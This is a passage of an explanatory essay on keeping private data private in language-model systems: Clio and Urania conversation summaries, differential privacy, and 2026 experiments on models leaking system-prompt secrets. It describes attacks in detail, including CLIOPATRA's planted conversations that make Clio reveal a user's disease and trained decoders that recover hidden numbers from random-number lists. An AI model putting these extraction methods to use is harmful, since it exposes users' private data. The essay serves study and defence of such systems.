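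This warning matters because many people take a refusal to mean yes. An employer who gets a bare "I can't help with that" may quietly drop a healthy applicant. The model would not have lied, but it would have left a false impression that one more sentence could have prevented. The Model Spec calls for refusals that reveal nothing, but it also discourages models from confirming that confidential instructions exist, which makes it harder to explain that the refusal is routine. A clinic can avoid this conflict by making the rule public, much as the court required the CIA to do.

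Even a well-explained refusal withholds a lot of harmless information. In the example with 1,000 applicants, the safer censor protects 20 people by refusing to say that 975 others don't have cancer. Some of those 975 would like the employer to know they don't have it. A nurse with a good reason to ask gets the same refusal as a nosy employer, unless the system can separately verify who is asking.

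The owner can make exceptions, as long as they depend on the questioner and not on the contents of the file. Exceptions based on patient consent are harder to handle. If the clinic waits until patients have seen their results before asking permission to share them, most healthy patients will agree and most patients with cancer will not. The model's refusal to answer will then point to cancer again, even though it has followed its rule. Asking everyone before the test helps, though patients who already suspect the result may still say no.

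## Summaries of private chatbot conversations, with and without differential privacy

Unlike the employer, who asked about Bob, a company that runs a chatbot usually wants to know about its users as a group, such as what they use the chatbot for. The answers are in conversations that may contain medical symptoms, CVs and business secrets. The company can have a language model read them instead of staff and report only general patterns. The users are then the data owners, and the company's analysts are the questioners.

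### How Clio works

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of this kind that Anthropic built for its chatbot, Claude. A small, cheap model first reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what task the user wanted done. It is instructed to leave out private information. If Alice asks for a jingle for her bakery and names the bakery and the village, the summary should say only that the user wants a jingle for a small business.

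Other software converts each summary into a list of numbers called an embedding, and summaries with similar meanings get similar embeddings. A standard method, k-means clustering, uses the embeddings to sort the conversations, often into thousands of groups. Clio then discards every group that has too few conversations or comes from too few accounts.

A larger model reads a sample of the summaries in each remaining group, along with some from other groups for contrast, and writes a title and a short description. It is again instructed to omit anything private. A text judge (a model that checks the wording of an output for secrets) then scores each description from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means the description could single out a person or a very small group, while 3 means it narrows the possibilities to several thousand people. Clio deletes descriptions that score below 3, and analysts browse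 the rest. One surviving title was "Roleplay as Dungeon Master for tabletop RPG adventures". Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations would cost about $49.

When Anthropic's safety staff look for abuse, they use a version without the minimum group sizes or the text judge, and they can trace results back to accounts. They used it to find a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam. For these runs, users' privacy depends on Anthropic's limits on who may see the results.

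### Testing Clio with its own judge

Tamkin and colleagues ran the text judge on 5,000 conversations at three stages. About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, as did about 1.5% of the individual summaries. None of the group descriptions scored below 4. To test the judge, Tamkin and colleagues added fictional private details to about half of a set of 1,237 descriptions. The judge classified 98% of the set correctly.

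These results are encouraging, but they mainly show that Clio removes details its judge can detect. The added details included names and addresses, which are easy to spot. A combination of ordinary details in a description can also expose someone. For example, a colleague who already knows a patient's age, sex and symptoms can learn their disease from a description that mentions all four.

Tamkin and colleagues wrote that Clio's rich descriptions made it difficult to apply a formal guarantee such as differential privacy.

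### The definition

Differential privacy compares two collections of data, *x* and *x′*, that are identical except that one also contains Alice's conversation. A randomized method *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *E* of possible outputs,

Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*x′*) ∈ *E*] + δ.

The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy loss, and smaller values give more protection. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases in which the main limit fails, and for now it can be zero. The rule applies whichever collection contains Alice's conversation, so every possible output must be almost equally likely with or without her conversation.

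By Bayes' rule, the output can then multiply an analyst's odds that Alice's conversation is in the collection by at most e^ε, which is about 2.718 when the privacy loss ε is 1. A suspicion of 50%, or even odds, can then rise to at most 2.718 to 1, or about 73%, and a suspicion of 1% can rise to at most about 2.7%.

This limit holds whatever else the analyst knows, unlike the probabilistic salary auditor's protection. But differential privacy doesn't prevent inferences from facts about groups. If a report shows that most nurses in a city ask the chatbot about burnout, readers may suspect that Alice, a nurse there, does too, just as they would if she had never used it.

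### Counting with noise

Suppose an analyst asks how many conversations are about bankruptcy. Alice's conversation can change the count by at most one. The system adds a random whole number *k*, positive or negative, drawn from a discrete version of the Laplace distribution:

Pr[noise = *k*] = (1 − e^−ε) / (1 + e^−ε) · e^(−ε|*k*|).

If ε is 1, the noise is zero about 46% of the time. Each step away from zero divides the probability by 2.718. Say the true count is 120 with Alice's conversation and 119 without it.

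| Published count | Probability with Alice | Probability without Alice |
|---|---|---|
| 118 | 6.3% | 17.0% |
| 119 | 17.0% | 46.2% |
| 120 | 46.2% | 17.0% |
| 121 | 17.0% | 6.3% |

The two probabilities in each row differ by a factor of 2.718, the most the definition allows. The published count is still useful because it is within three of the true count about 97% of the time. The typical size of the noise is the same whatever the true count, so it is negligible when the true count is 12,000 but makes the answer nearly worthless when the true count is 2.

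Totals need more noise because one person can change them by more. If salaries range from zero to $100,000, the noise at a privacy loss of 1 is typically about $141,000. That is only about 0.2% of a $60 million payroll for a thousand people, but it prevents a manager who knows 999 of the salaries from working out the last one with any useful accuracy.

### The privacy budget

An analyst who repeated the bankruptcy question with fresh noise each time could average the answers and get close to the true count. Differential privacy accounts for this by adding the privacy losses of the outputs. If one output is (ε₁, δ₁)-differentially private and another is (ε₂, δ₂), the two together are (ε₁ + ε₂, δ₁ + δ₂).

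Ten questions with a loss of 1 each therefore have a total loss of up to 10, and e¹⁰ is about 22,000. In the worst case, that can turn a 1% suspicion into one of more than 99%. To prevent this, the data owner sets a privacy budget, the total loss allowed over all questions. With a budget of 1, each of ten questions can have a loss of 0.1, but the typical noise in a count then grows from 1.4 to 14.

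A budget also solves some of the salary auditors' problems. When it runs out, the system has to refuse further questions, but that refusal is simulatable because it depends only on how much of the budget earlier questions used. If all questioners share one budget, they gain nothing by pooling their answers. And if the amount each question uses is fixed in advance, the system needs to store only a running total, not the questions or its answers.

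People can also do anything with a published output without adding to the privacy loss, as long as they don't use the private data again.

### How Urania works

At Google, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) used that last property to build *Urania*, a differentially private counterpart to Clio. As in Clio, a model first summarizes each conversation and software turns the summaries into embeddings. The clustering method then adds noise when it chooses the centre of each group, and each conversation joins the group with the nearest centre. Urania also adds noise to the size of each group and skips groups whose noisy size is too small.

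For the remaining groups, a model picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most frequent ones. A model then writes the group's title and description from those keywords alone, so nothing it writes can increase the privacy loss.

The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on any model following an instruction to leave out private details. Google Research's *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* gives this as an advantage over Clio, whose protection may weaken when its models change.

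Liu and colleagues tested Urania at four privacy settings on a public collection of chatbot conversations. They checked how many of the topics found by a simplified version of Clio also appeared in Urania's summaries. The total privacy losses below include 1 for the group sizes and 1 for building the keyword list.

| Privacy setting | Total ε | Largest possible change in odds | Topics recovered |
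|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | no limit | no limit | 91% |
| Very low | 17 | 24 million | 72% |
| Low | 14 | 1.2 million | 46% |
| Medium | 8 | 3,000 | 27% |
| High | 5 | 150 | 8% |

At the strictest setting, Urania loses most of the topics, yet its formal limit still allows an attacker's suspicion about a user to rise from 50% to more than 99%. A real attacker may never come close to that worst case, but it means that none of these settings gives ordinary users a strong privacy guarantee.

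Some descriptions also become vague. When one user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the simplified Clio filed the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication". Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", possibly because "Russian" wasn't on the keyword list. Language models chose Urania's summaries over the simplified Clio's in 62% to 70% of comparisons, but when they scored the summaries separately, both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5.

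Liu and colleagues also tested whether the summaries revealed that a collection of 100 conversations included a particular medical one. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection, their detector scored 0.58 against the simplified Clio and 0.53 against Urania. Over 200 runs, a difference that small could easily be chance, so Urania's privacy proof is a stronger argument for it than this test.

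### The case for informal safeguards

Clio can describe unexpected uses in specific terms, while Urania is limited to its keywords. Clio can also report rarer behaviour. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations and found that requests that broke the company's election rules made up about 0.002%, or about five conversations. Noise with a typical size of 14 would hide a count that small.

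Outside researchers have also started to use Clio, which Anthropic has renamed Anthropic Insights. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The teams received only percentages and descriptions of groups of conversations. Anthropic staff read every description before handing it over, and removed or edited 1.8% to 3.3% of the groups in each study.

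Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) reports that the company also gave the results to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify users. They couldn't identify anyone, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users in a group.

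*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) provides the best evidence against relying on such safeguards. (Kairouz also co-wrote Urania.) The researchers attacked their own copy of Clio by planting conversations designed to make it reveal what someone else had written. They targeted 100 invented medical conversations, each tested among 1,000 real ones from a public collection. The attacker knew the user's age, sex and one symptom, and wanted to learn the disease.

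When Clio ran on Qwen models, the attacker named a disease for 65% of the targets and was correct about 98% of the time. With Claude models, for which Anthropic had written Clio's instructions, the attacker got an answer for only 17% of the targets, but every answer was correct. In a larger test with 100,000 conversations and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the share of targets for which the attacker got an answer with Claude fell to 2%.

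Annamalai and colleagues gave the text judge 163 descriptions from which they had extracted a disease, and it rejected none of them. It gave the top score to more than half of them, on the grounds that they contained no names and that age, sex and symptoms were too common to identify anyone. The judge's 98% accuracy in Anthropic's test is therefore weak evidence of how well it detects combinations of details.

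Anthropic says someone could plant conversations, but that the effort would be "far out of proportion to the reward". It doesn't announce which dates a study covers until afterwards, and planted conversations would have to survive random sampling and human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers or their acquaintances could know a study's details in advance, and that the Imperial College audit didn't test this kind of attack.

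If a study samples one conversation in a thousand, the target's conversation probably won't be included, so the attack is a poor way to learn about one chosen person. This protection comes from the sampling, so it disappears if Anthropic analyses most of its traffic, and it doesn't help people whose conversations are in the sample.

A formal guarantee can also be too loose to help. Annamalai and colleagues tried the same attack on a version of Urania built with Claude models. With ε at 25, 48% of the diseases the attack extracted were correct, compared with 100% for Clio. With ε at 50, 65% were correct with Claude models and 100% with Qwen models.

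### Stronger guarantees in 2026

Google has since used Urania with a much smaller privacy loss. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) studied 2.1 million conversations in which people created or edited images with Google's Gemini. They report a total ε of at most 0.04 for all their aggregate statistics, so the statistics could raise a suspicion from 50% to only 51%. Random sampling helps keep the loss for each conversation low, and a large sample makes the noise less noticeable. The questions were also broad, such as what share of conversations in a group asked to change an image's background.

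*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026), another Google project, aims to keep more detail. Analysts list their questions in advance. One model identifies which facts are needed to answer them, such as a patient's symptoms and the tests a doctor suggested, and another records those facts for each conversation. The system then publishes a table of invented rows whose overall statistics roughly match the real ones. Analysts can query this table as often as they like without further privacy loss. On a public collection of conversations, SHIP's accuracy on questions with definite answers was 12.7 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier method.

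These guarantees have two gaps. First, Urania's guarantee covers each conversation separately, but many users have several. If someone has ten conversations about the same illness and the privacy loss is 1 for each, the limit on what the output reveals about that person is again a factor of 22,000. Second, the guarantee covers only the published output, and the company still holds the conversations. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) addresses the second gap by processing the data in secure enclaves.

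### Writing text from many records at once

Urania protects its text by not showing the conversations to the model that writes it. Another method lets private records influence each word directly. It relies on the fact that a language model scores every possible next word and picks one at random, favouring those with high scores.

Suppose a hospital wants to publish an invented discharge letter that resembles its real ones. It takes 100 real letters, gives each to a separate copy of a model, and asks every copy to write a similar letter. Each copy scores the possible next words. Software limits the scores to between −*c* and *c*, averages them across the copies, and picks one word at random using the averages. It adds that word to all 100 drafts and repeats. A phrase that appears in most of the letters gets a high average. Bob's name appears in only one letter, so the score from the copy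 given that letter counts for a hundredth of the name's average.

With *n* letters, leaving out Bob's changes any average by at most *c*/*n*. At the model's standard level of randomness, a word's probability is proportional to e raised to its average score. Leaving out Bob's letter therefore changes both this quantity and its sum over all words by a factor of at most e^(*c*/*n*), so the privacy loss for each word is at most 2*c*/*n*. The random choice of words already provides the necessary noise.

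If *c* is 10, using 100 letters gives a loss of 0.2 per word, which adds up to 20 for a 100-word letter. A more careful method of adding the losses reduces this to about 5, if δ is one in 100,000. Using 1,000 letters cuts the simple total to 2, but generating the letter then takes about 1,000 times as much computation as generating an ordinary one.

Kareem Amin and colleagues at Google used this approach in 2024 to generate thousands of synthetic texts, while earlier attempts had produced fewer than ten at reasonable privacy settings. They also saved much of the privacy budget by not using it on words that a model could predict without any private records.

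### Why it can't answer questions about Bob

An employer who wants to know whether Bob has cancer would learn almost nothing from the hospital's invented letter. More noise or a cleverer method wouldn't change that, because differential privacy is meant to hide what the employer wants to know.

Suppose a clinic answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether Bob has cancer, and its answer is correct with probability *p* whether or not he does. The probability of a "yes" is then *p* if he has cancer and 1 − *p* if he doesn't. With a loss of 1, *p* can be at most 2.718 times 1 − *p*, which limits it to 73%. A nurse couldn't rely on an answer that is wrong more than a quarter of the time. With a loss of 5, the answer could be right 99.3% of the time, but it would hardly protect Bob.

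The same applies to a single document. A differentially private summary of one contract would have to be almost as likely to be produced if the contract weren't there, so it could reveal very little about the contract's contents. For this reason, Chen and colleagues restrict their system to questions about whole collections.

Differential privacy therefore suits a company that wants to know what its users do, or a hospital that wants to know how many patients have a disease. It doesn't suit a landlord asking whether one tenant earns more than $60,000, or an investor comparing two business plans. In those cases the data owner wants to reveal a specific fact about one person or document, and has to decide which fact to reveal.

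## Language models told to keep a word or a number secret

When a landlord asks about one tenant, the answer has to be exact, so noise can't protect the rest of the tenant's file. A simpler approach is to give a model the whole file and instruct it to keep everything but the answer secret. Two experiments from 2026 tested how well models follow such an instruction when nobody tries to trick them. The models never openly gave the secret away, but another model could often work it out from what they wrote.

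### A secret word and a short story

Holtzman and West put a word such as "violin", "patience" or "invoice" in a model's system prompt and told the model not to mention, refer to or hint at it. They then asked for a short story on any subject. None of the stories contained the secret word. But Claude Sonnet 4.6, given "violin", wrote about a woman who finds "a stringed instrument, slender and elegant" and draws a bow across it. Claude Opus 4.6, given "lighthouse", wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens.

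Holtzman and West used a two-choice test to catch fainter traces of the secret. A guesser, normally the same model that wrote the stories, reads two stories written with different secret words. It is given one of the two words and has to choose the story that goes with it, so a guesser that got no information from the stories would be right half the time. The 15 secret words make 105 pairs of stories. Each pair was tested four times, once for each combination of target word and story order, which gives 420 trials per model. The order matters because some guessers tend to choose the first story. DeepSeek V3.2 chose it 76% of the time when the order was fixed.

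In the free guessing test, the guesser reads one story and tries to name the word. It gets up to 20 attempts and sees its earlier wrong guesses. The table gives the results of both tests, and the results with a stronger instruction to actively hide the word.

| Model | Right story, "don't reveal" | Right story, "actively hide" | Word named, out of 30 ("don't reveal") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 27% | 8 |
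| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 25% | 14 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78% | 47% | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 26% | 8 |
| Grok 4 | 64% | 30% | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 21% | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 42% | 9% | 1 |

Naming the exact word is much harder than choosing between two stories, but the guesser did it for nearly half of Opus's stories. The scores just below 50% are harder to interpret. Holtzman and West also count these as leakage, because guessing would rarely score as low as 42% over 420 trials. But those trials reuse the same few stories, and GPT-5.4 was always right about "entropy" and never about "bracket", so a few unusual stories could account for much of the difference from 50%.

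The choice of words also matters. With 15 randomly chosen ordinary nouns, such as "cheek" and "panel", the four models that had leaked most scored between 60% and 70%. But a better reader can find more. Opus matched DeepSeek's stories to their words 87% of the time, compared with 78% for DeepSeek itself.

The instruction not to reveal the word helped most models hide it. When the prompt gave the word without mentioning secrecy, guessers picked the right story at least 97% of the time for four of the five models compared. For Opus, the fifth, they were right 78% of the time with or without the instruction.

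### Writing away from the secret

The stronger instruction told the model to avoid any theme, image or word that a reader could associate with the secret. Most guessers then picked the wrong story far more often than the right one. When the secret was "patience", Opus wrote about a man who hurls a plate at the wall and drives off at over ninety miles an hour, so a guesser looking for patience would naturally choose the other story.

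Reliably wrong guesses are as useful as reliably right ones, because anyone who knows that the model had this instruction can reverse them. For GPT-5.4, reversing each guess would give the right story 91% of the time. Of the seven models, only DeepSeek came close to writing neutrally.

The stronger instruction did protect against free guessing. Across all seven models, guessers named the word in 45 of 210 trials under the ordinary instruction and in only 2 of 210 under the stronger one. It is much easier to see that a story about a furious man doesn't fit "patience" than to work out from the story alone which word its writer was avoiding.

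Several stories together can reveal more than a single story. Under the stronger instruction, Sonnet set at least 10 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, including those for "violin" and "copper". When the secret was "lighthouse", it set the story in a hospital waiting room. A reader who knew Sonnet's habit could have guessed the secret from the missing lighthouse.

### Decoys, model size and short jokes

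Holtzman and West also tried giving the model a decoy, a second word to focus on instead of the secret. With Llama 4, guessers could no longer match the secret to the story (51%), but they could match the decoy (71%). The decoy worked only partly for DeepSeek and Opus, and hardly at all for Sonnet. In 75 free guessing trials, guessers named the secret 12 times and the decoy 9 times, but never both for the same story. A decoy seems to change the story's subject, which may be enough if the decoy is harmless.

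Larger models leaked more. Stories by Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) showed no detectable leakage, but guessers scored 84% on stories by a Llama model with 70 billion. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the score rose from 59% at 4 billion parameters to about 83% at 12 billion. Larger models may be better at keeping track of the prompt throughout a story. If each model also guessed from its own stories, as in the main test, part of the increase may be because larger models are better guessers.

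Short jokes showed no leakage, with scores between 46% and 55%. Opus told the same joke, about atoms making everything up, for 11 of the 15 secrets and a joke about a library for the other four. Jokes several paragraphs long did leak, with scores of 72% for Sonnet and 70% for DeepSeek. Five-paragraph essays leaked clearly only for Llama 4.

The short jokes may still leak information about the secret. With no secret in its prompt, Opus told the library joke every time. If that pattern is stable, the atoms joke shows that Opus has a secret in its prompt, and the library joke narrows the 15 possible words to four. The guessers missed this because they had never seen Opus's other jokes, but a reader who had studied the model beforehand could have noticed it.

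### Recovering a secret number

Fairoze and colleagues gave their attacker that kind of preparation. They tested eight commercial models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and described the test as a game in which the experimenter puts a random number in the model's system prompt and tells the model never to reveal it. The attacker sends a series of harmless requests, reads the replies and guesses the number. In the general version, the attacker guesses whether some statement about the hidden text is true. For numbers, the attacker picks one of ten values for each digit.

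The attacker prepares by using the same model, which anyone can pay to use. They make up 1,000 secrets of their own, put each one in a system prompt, and collect ten replies to every request. Since they know the secret behind each reply, they can train a decoder, a small language model that reads a reply and estimates how likely each digit is. In the game itself, the attacker combines the evidence from all the replies. If the requests are *p*₁, …, *p*ₖ and the replies *r*₁, …, *r*ₖ, the best guess is the value *b* that maximizes

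P(*r*₁ | *p*₁, *b*) × P(*r*₂ | *p*₂, *b*) × … × P(*r*ₖ | *p*ₖ, *b*).

All eight models refused all 160 direct requests for the number, but the decoders often recovered it anyway. They recovered every two-digit secret from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, where a random guess would succeed 1% of the time. For four-digit secrets, they recovered the whole number 82% of the time with Opus and 44% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 0.01% by chance. The 82% came from an attacker who chose each request based on the digits already recovered; with fixed requests, the rate for Opus was 44%. For eight-digit secrets, the best result was 41% of the individual digits, compared with 10% by chance.

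GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast resisted the attack. They leaked much less than the other models when the secret had two digits, and Fairoze and colleagues report that their leakage never exceeded chance at four digits or more. More training data didn't help the decoder with these two models, which suggests that their replies contained little information about the secret.

These are best-case results, because Fairoze and colleagues report the request and decoder that worked best for each model and length. Such selection can inflate a weak result, but it can't turn 1% into 100%. At two digits, the decoder had also seen every possible answer during training, though this matters less because a real attacker could train a decoder on all 100 numbers too. At four digits, the fixed-request decoders had seen only 5 of the 98 test numbers.

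Requests for lists and grids of random numbers leaked the most, while requests for recipes, quizzes and other open-ended text leaked nothing detectable about two-digit secrets. The attack was fairly cheap. Collecting the replies for a two-digit decoder cost about $134 for Opus, and the more elaborate four-digit attack cost about $5,000. An attacker pays this once and can then use the decoder against any customer of the same model.

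An attacker who also sends hostile instructions can extract much more. Fairoze and colleagues recovered complete nine-digit Social Security numbers from test assistants in 52 of 70 trials with Opus and 29 of 70 with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### The number that never comes up

The likely explanation for the leaks in lists of random numbers is suppression, which means that a model avoids saying the value it has to protect. Suppose a model holds the number 42, and a user keeps asking for random numbers from 00 to 99. If the model never says 42 and picks the other 99 numbers equally often, the user will eventually have seen every number except one. That takes an average of

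99 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/99) ≈ 513 draws.

At 20 numbers per reply, this comes to about 26 replies. Each reply is an ordinary list of random numbers with nothing wrong in it, and the secret becomes visible only when someone puts the lists together.

Real models only partly avoid their secrets. Fairoze and colleagues measure suppression as 1 − P(secret)/10⁻ᴺ, where P(secret) is the share of the model's *N*-digit numbers that match the secret. A score of 1 means the secret never appears, and 0 means it appears as often as chance predicts. Opus scored 0.63, so its secret still appeared about 37% as often as chance predicts. In 1,000 draws of a two-digit number, the secret would come up about four times and each other number about ten times, but one or two of the others might be just as rare by luck. Models also favour some numbers even when they have no secret. The decoder must measure these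 biases for each model before it can identify the secret's effect.

To check this explanation, Fairoze and colleagues placed several other numbers of the same length alongside the secret. In the simplest version of this test, the decoder found Opus's protected number 38% of the time and the unprotected ones no more often than chance. The instruction to protect the number therefore created the pattern, since being in the context window was not enough to make a number leak in this way.

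In the stories, by contrast, the word influences the plot even without any instruction, and telling the model to keep it secret usually weakens the effect. A model writing fiction can move towards the secret word's subject or away from it, but a list of random numbers has no subject, so the model leaks its secret mainly through what it omits.

### Sterner instructions, more leakage

If suppression causes the leak, a more forceful instruction should make it worse. Fairoze and colleagues tested five wordings with two-digit secrets. With the brief instruction "Keep it private", the decoder identified about 5% of Opus's digits, no better than chance. With the standard instruction, which forbids revealing, hinting at or encoding the secret, it identified 43%. With a long formal policy that lists the model's obligations, it identified 64%. GPT-5.4 showed a similar pattern, but Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked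 about equally under all five wordings.

The decoder had trained only on replies to the standard instruction, so it may have done badly with the brief one partly because the replies looked unfamiliar. Unfamiliarity can't explain why it did better with the formal policy than with the standard instruction. The test used only ten secrets, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the results give owners good reason to test a longer warning before relying on it.

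Across the eight models, those that suppressed more also leaked more, with a rank correlation of 0.95 (1 would mean that the two orders matched perfectly). This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models fall into a group that suppresses and leaks and a group that does little of either. Two such groups produce a high correlation even if suppression doesn't predict leakage within either group. Among the three clearly leaky models in this comparison, the correlation was 0.50, which is indistinguishable from no relationship with so few models. GPT-5.4 suppressed its secret slightly more than Opus did but leaked less.

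Later stages of training also seem to make a model leak more. Fairoze and colleagues examined successive versions of OLMo-3-32B-Think, an openly available model trained first on general text and later to follow instructions and solve problems with checkable answers. The decoder's remaining uncertainty about a two-digit secret fell from 2.91 bits for the earliest version to 1.37 for the last, or roughly from seven or eight equally likely numbers to two or three. The broader claim that more capable models leak more is less secure, because it rests partly on a comparison of eight models that loses statistical significance if either of two particular models is left out.

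### What a text judge misses

Developers often check for leaks with a judge that reads the text, as Anthropic does in Clio. But a judge that reads only one list of random numbers can't detect that the secret number, 42, has been missing from the last 26 lists.

Replies in ordinary prose can also reveal a secret. Fairoze and colleagues gave six of the models a one-digit secret and 178 requests that real people had sent to a chatbot, then deleted every digit from the replies. A decoder that used only the general meaning of the remaining text identified Opus's secret 61% of the time, against 10% by chance. For GPT-5.4, a decoder that used only the reply's length was right 41% of the time. These figures come from just 80 test cases and a secret with ten possible values, but no text judge would have objected to the replies.

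Another test used memories that a personal assistant might hold about its user, taken from the CIMemories benchmark. Opus received 15 randomly chosen facts about one invented person and wrote routine texts such as emails. The decoder had to determine whether a particular fact had been in the context window. In one email explaining a change in productivity at work, Opus mentioned four days of leave for a court case, and both the decoder and a text judge detected that fact. Only the decoder detected that the context had also included a fact about two books on adoption, which the email never mentioned.

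Fairoze and colleagues scored each method by its advantage, the share of present facts it detected minus the share of absent facts it wrongly reported. The decoder scored 0.319, detecting 64% of the facts that were present but also reporting 32% of those that weren't. The text judge scored 0.058. When they set the decoder to raise as few false alarms as the judge, it detected 14% of the facts that were present, compared with the judge's 8%. An attacker would learn something from the decoder but couldn't rely on any single guess.

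Judges also miss leaks that are plain in the text. Fujita, Nishiyama and Sakuma (2026), in *Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)*, tested eleven models on limits such as "you may mention the country, but not the state or city". For a person born in San Francisco, "from California" breaks this limit without naming the city. Checking replies for the exact private value missed more than 80% of the violations. In most of them, a reader would have had to infer the fact. One model had to keep a person's occupation private but wrote that the person designs "individualized education programs", which is what a special-education teacher does.

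Language models with no special guidance found these violations about as well as a search for exact word matches. On a combined measure of missed violations and false alarms, where 100 is perfect, they scored 26 or 31 depending on the model, and the search scored 29. Fujita and colleagues reached 57 to 62 by giving the model detailed rules and a map of which places, ages and jobs belong to which broader categories. This method still makes many errors, and someone has to create the map in advance.

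### How far the results reach

The number decoder works only if the attacker knows how many digits the secret has. This is often easy to guess, since a landlord, for example, can assume that a tenant's salary has five. The attacker also needs to know which model has the secret, though a decoder trained on one model sometimes partly worked on another.

The secrets in these tests were random numbers, but a real secret such as a salary is more predictable, which could make it easier to guess. The first digit of a salary also reveals the most, since it narrows a five-digit figure to a range of $10,000. In the eight-digit test, the decoder always recovered the first digit from Gemini 3.1 Pro but did much worse on the later ones. However, an intermediary that handles questions about a tenancy has no reason to produce hundreds of random numbers, and could refuse to.

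Holtzman and West tested single words in creative writing, where a model is unusually free to choose its subject. The memory test covered only one user's profile. Neither experiment covers the tested models' successors, such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Fujita and colleagues compared Sonnet 5 with Sonnet 4.6 and found no clear improvement. One of their two judges counted more violations for the newer model, and the other counted slightly fewer.

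No other group seems to have repeated either experiment in full, but related work points to similar conclusions. *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (Gonen, Blevins and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "semantic leakage" for when an irrelevant detail in a prompt influences what a model writes. It found leakage in every model it tested, and more in models trained to follow instructions. *Context Inference Attacks Without Jailbreaks* reports that an attacker recovered hidden information from models that handle both images and text with up to 80% success, using only harmless questions and a weaker stand-in model.

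*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication of the story experiment. Ramnauth and Scassellati told a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to avoid a concept, for example by describing a kitchen without mentioning knives. The model never used the forbidden words, but its text was slightly closer in meaning to the concept than text written without the instruction, by 0.012 on their similarity scale. A guesser could easily overlook such a small shift, which fits with Holtzman and West's failure to detect leakage in a model of that size.

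Holtzman and West cite a mathematical proof in support, but it does not cover their experiment. The proof, in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026), concerns a model that has to think of a word and then answer guesses about its letters using only the public conversation. Suppose both "cat" and "car" fit the conversation so far, and the player guesses T. The correct answer depends on the word, but the model sees the same text in either case, so it can't be sure to answer consistently. Putting the word in a hidden system prompt removes this problem because the model can look it up every time. The proof therefore does not show whether a model can keep such a word secret.

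### Leaving the model less to choose

Short replies limit how much can leak. A choice among *N* options reveals at most log₂ *N* bits, so a yes-or-no reply reveals at most one bit and a choice from a fixed list reveals a few. Free text has no fixed limit. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) uses these limits to decide how far to trust a model's output.

*L3M* (2026) describes a system that limits how much a program can reveal about private data. The program that holds the data has no internet access. A second program, which has internet access but no private data, prepares a menu, and the first picks an item from it. With 256 items, the choice reveals at most eight bits, however many files the first program has read.

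The limit applies only to individual replies, so the system still has to count how many questions it answers, as with the seventeen questions about one salary.

Whether the model can choose between acceptable replies matters more than how short the reply is. If someone asks whether a salary is above $60,000, only one reply is correct, and a model that always gives it in a fixed form leaks nothing beyond the permitted answer. If someone asks for a random digit, the reply is just as short, but the secret can influence which digit the model picks, as it can when someone asks for any joke. A fixed format therefore works best for factual questions. For a judgement, such as which of two business plans is riskier, it limits the leak to one bit per question but can't ensure that the model based its answer on the right things.

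Requests that have nothing to do with the private data are easier to handle. A random-number generator that has no access to the secret can't avoid it when picking a number. A copy of the model without the tenant's file can write a story or tell a joke without revealing anything in the file. Both solutions need a gate that sorts requests before they reach the model with the data.

Some tasks need free text based on a private document, such as rewriting a medical note without the patient's name. *DP-Fusion* (Thareja, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this that limits the influence of words the owner marks as sensitive. At each step, the system runs the model once with those words and once without them, which gives two sets of probabilities for the next word. It mixes the two, using as much of the probabilities from the first run as a preset limit allows, and picks the next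 word from the mixture.

In the example of 42, the model would say 42 in 1% of draws if it had no secret, and would never say it when keeping the number secret. If it mixes the two, behaving as if it had no secret nine times out of ten, it says 42 in 0.9% of draws. An observer would then need roughly 100,000 draws to identify the number reliably, compared with about 513 without mixing. The secret is much safer, but someone who can ask for as many numbers as they like can still find it.

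The guarantee also covers only the words the owner has marked. If a note names a disease once and describes its symptoms three times, and the owner marks only the name, the symptoms can still influence every sentence.

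## Personal assistants that hold a user's memories

Marking sensitive words in advance works only if they are sensitive for every reader. Much of the information a personal assistant holds about its user is sensitive only for some readers. Bob's blood pressure belongs in a message to his doctor but not in one to his landlord, and the reverse is true of his salary. An assistant that writes both messages can't use the same list of sensitive words for each.

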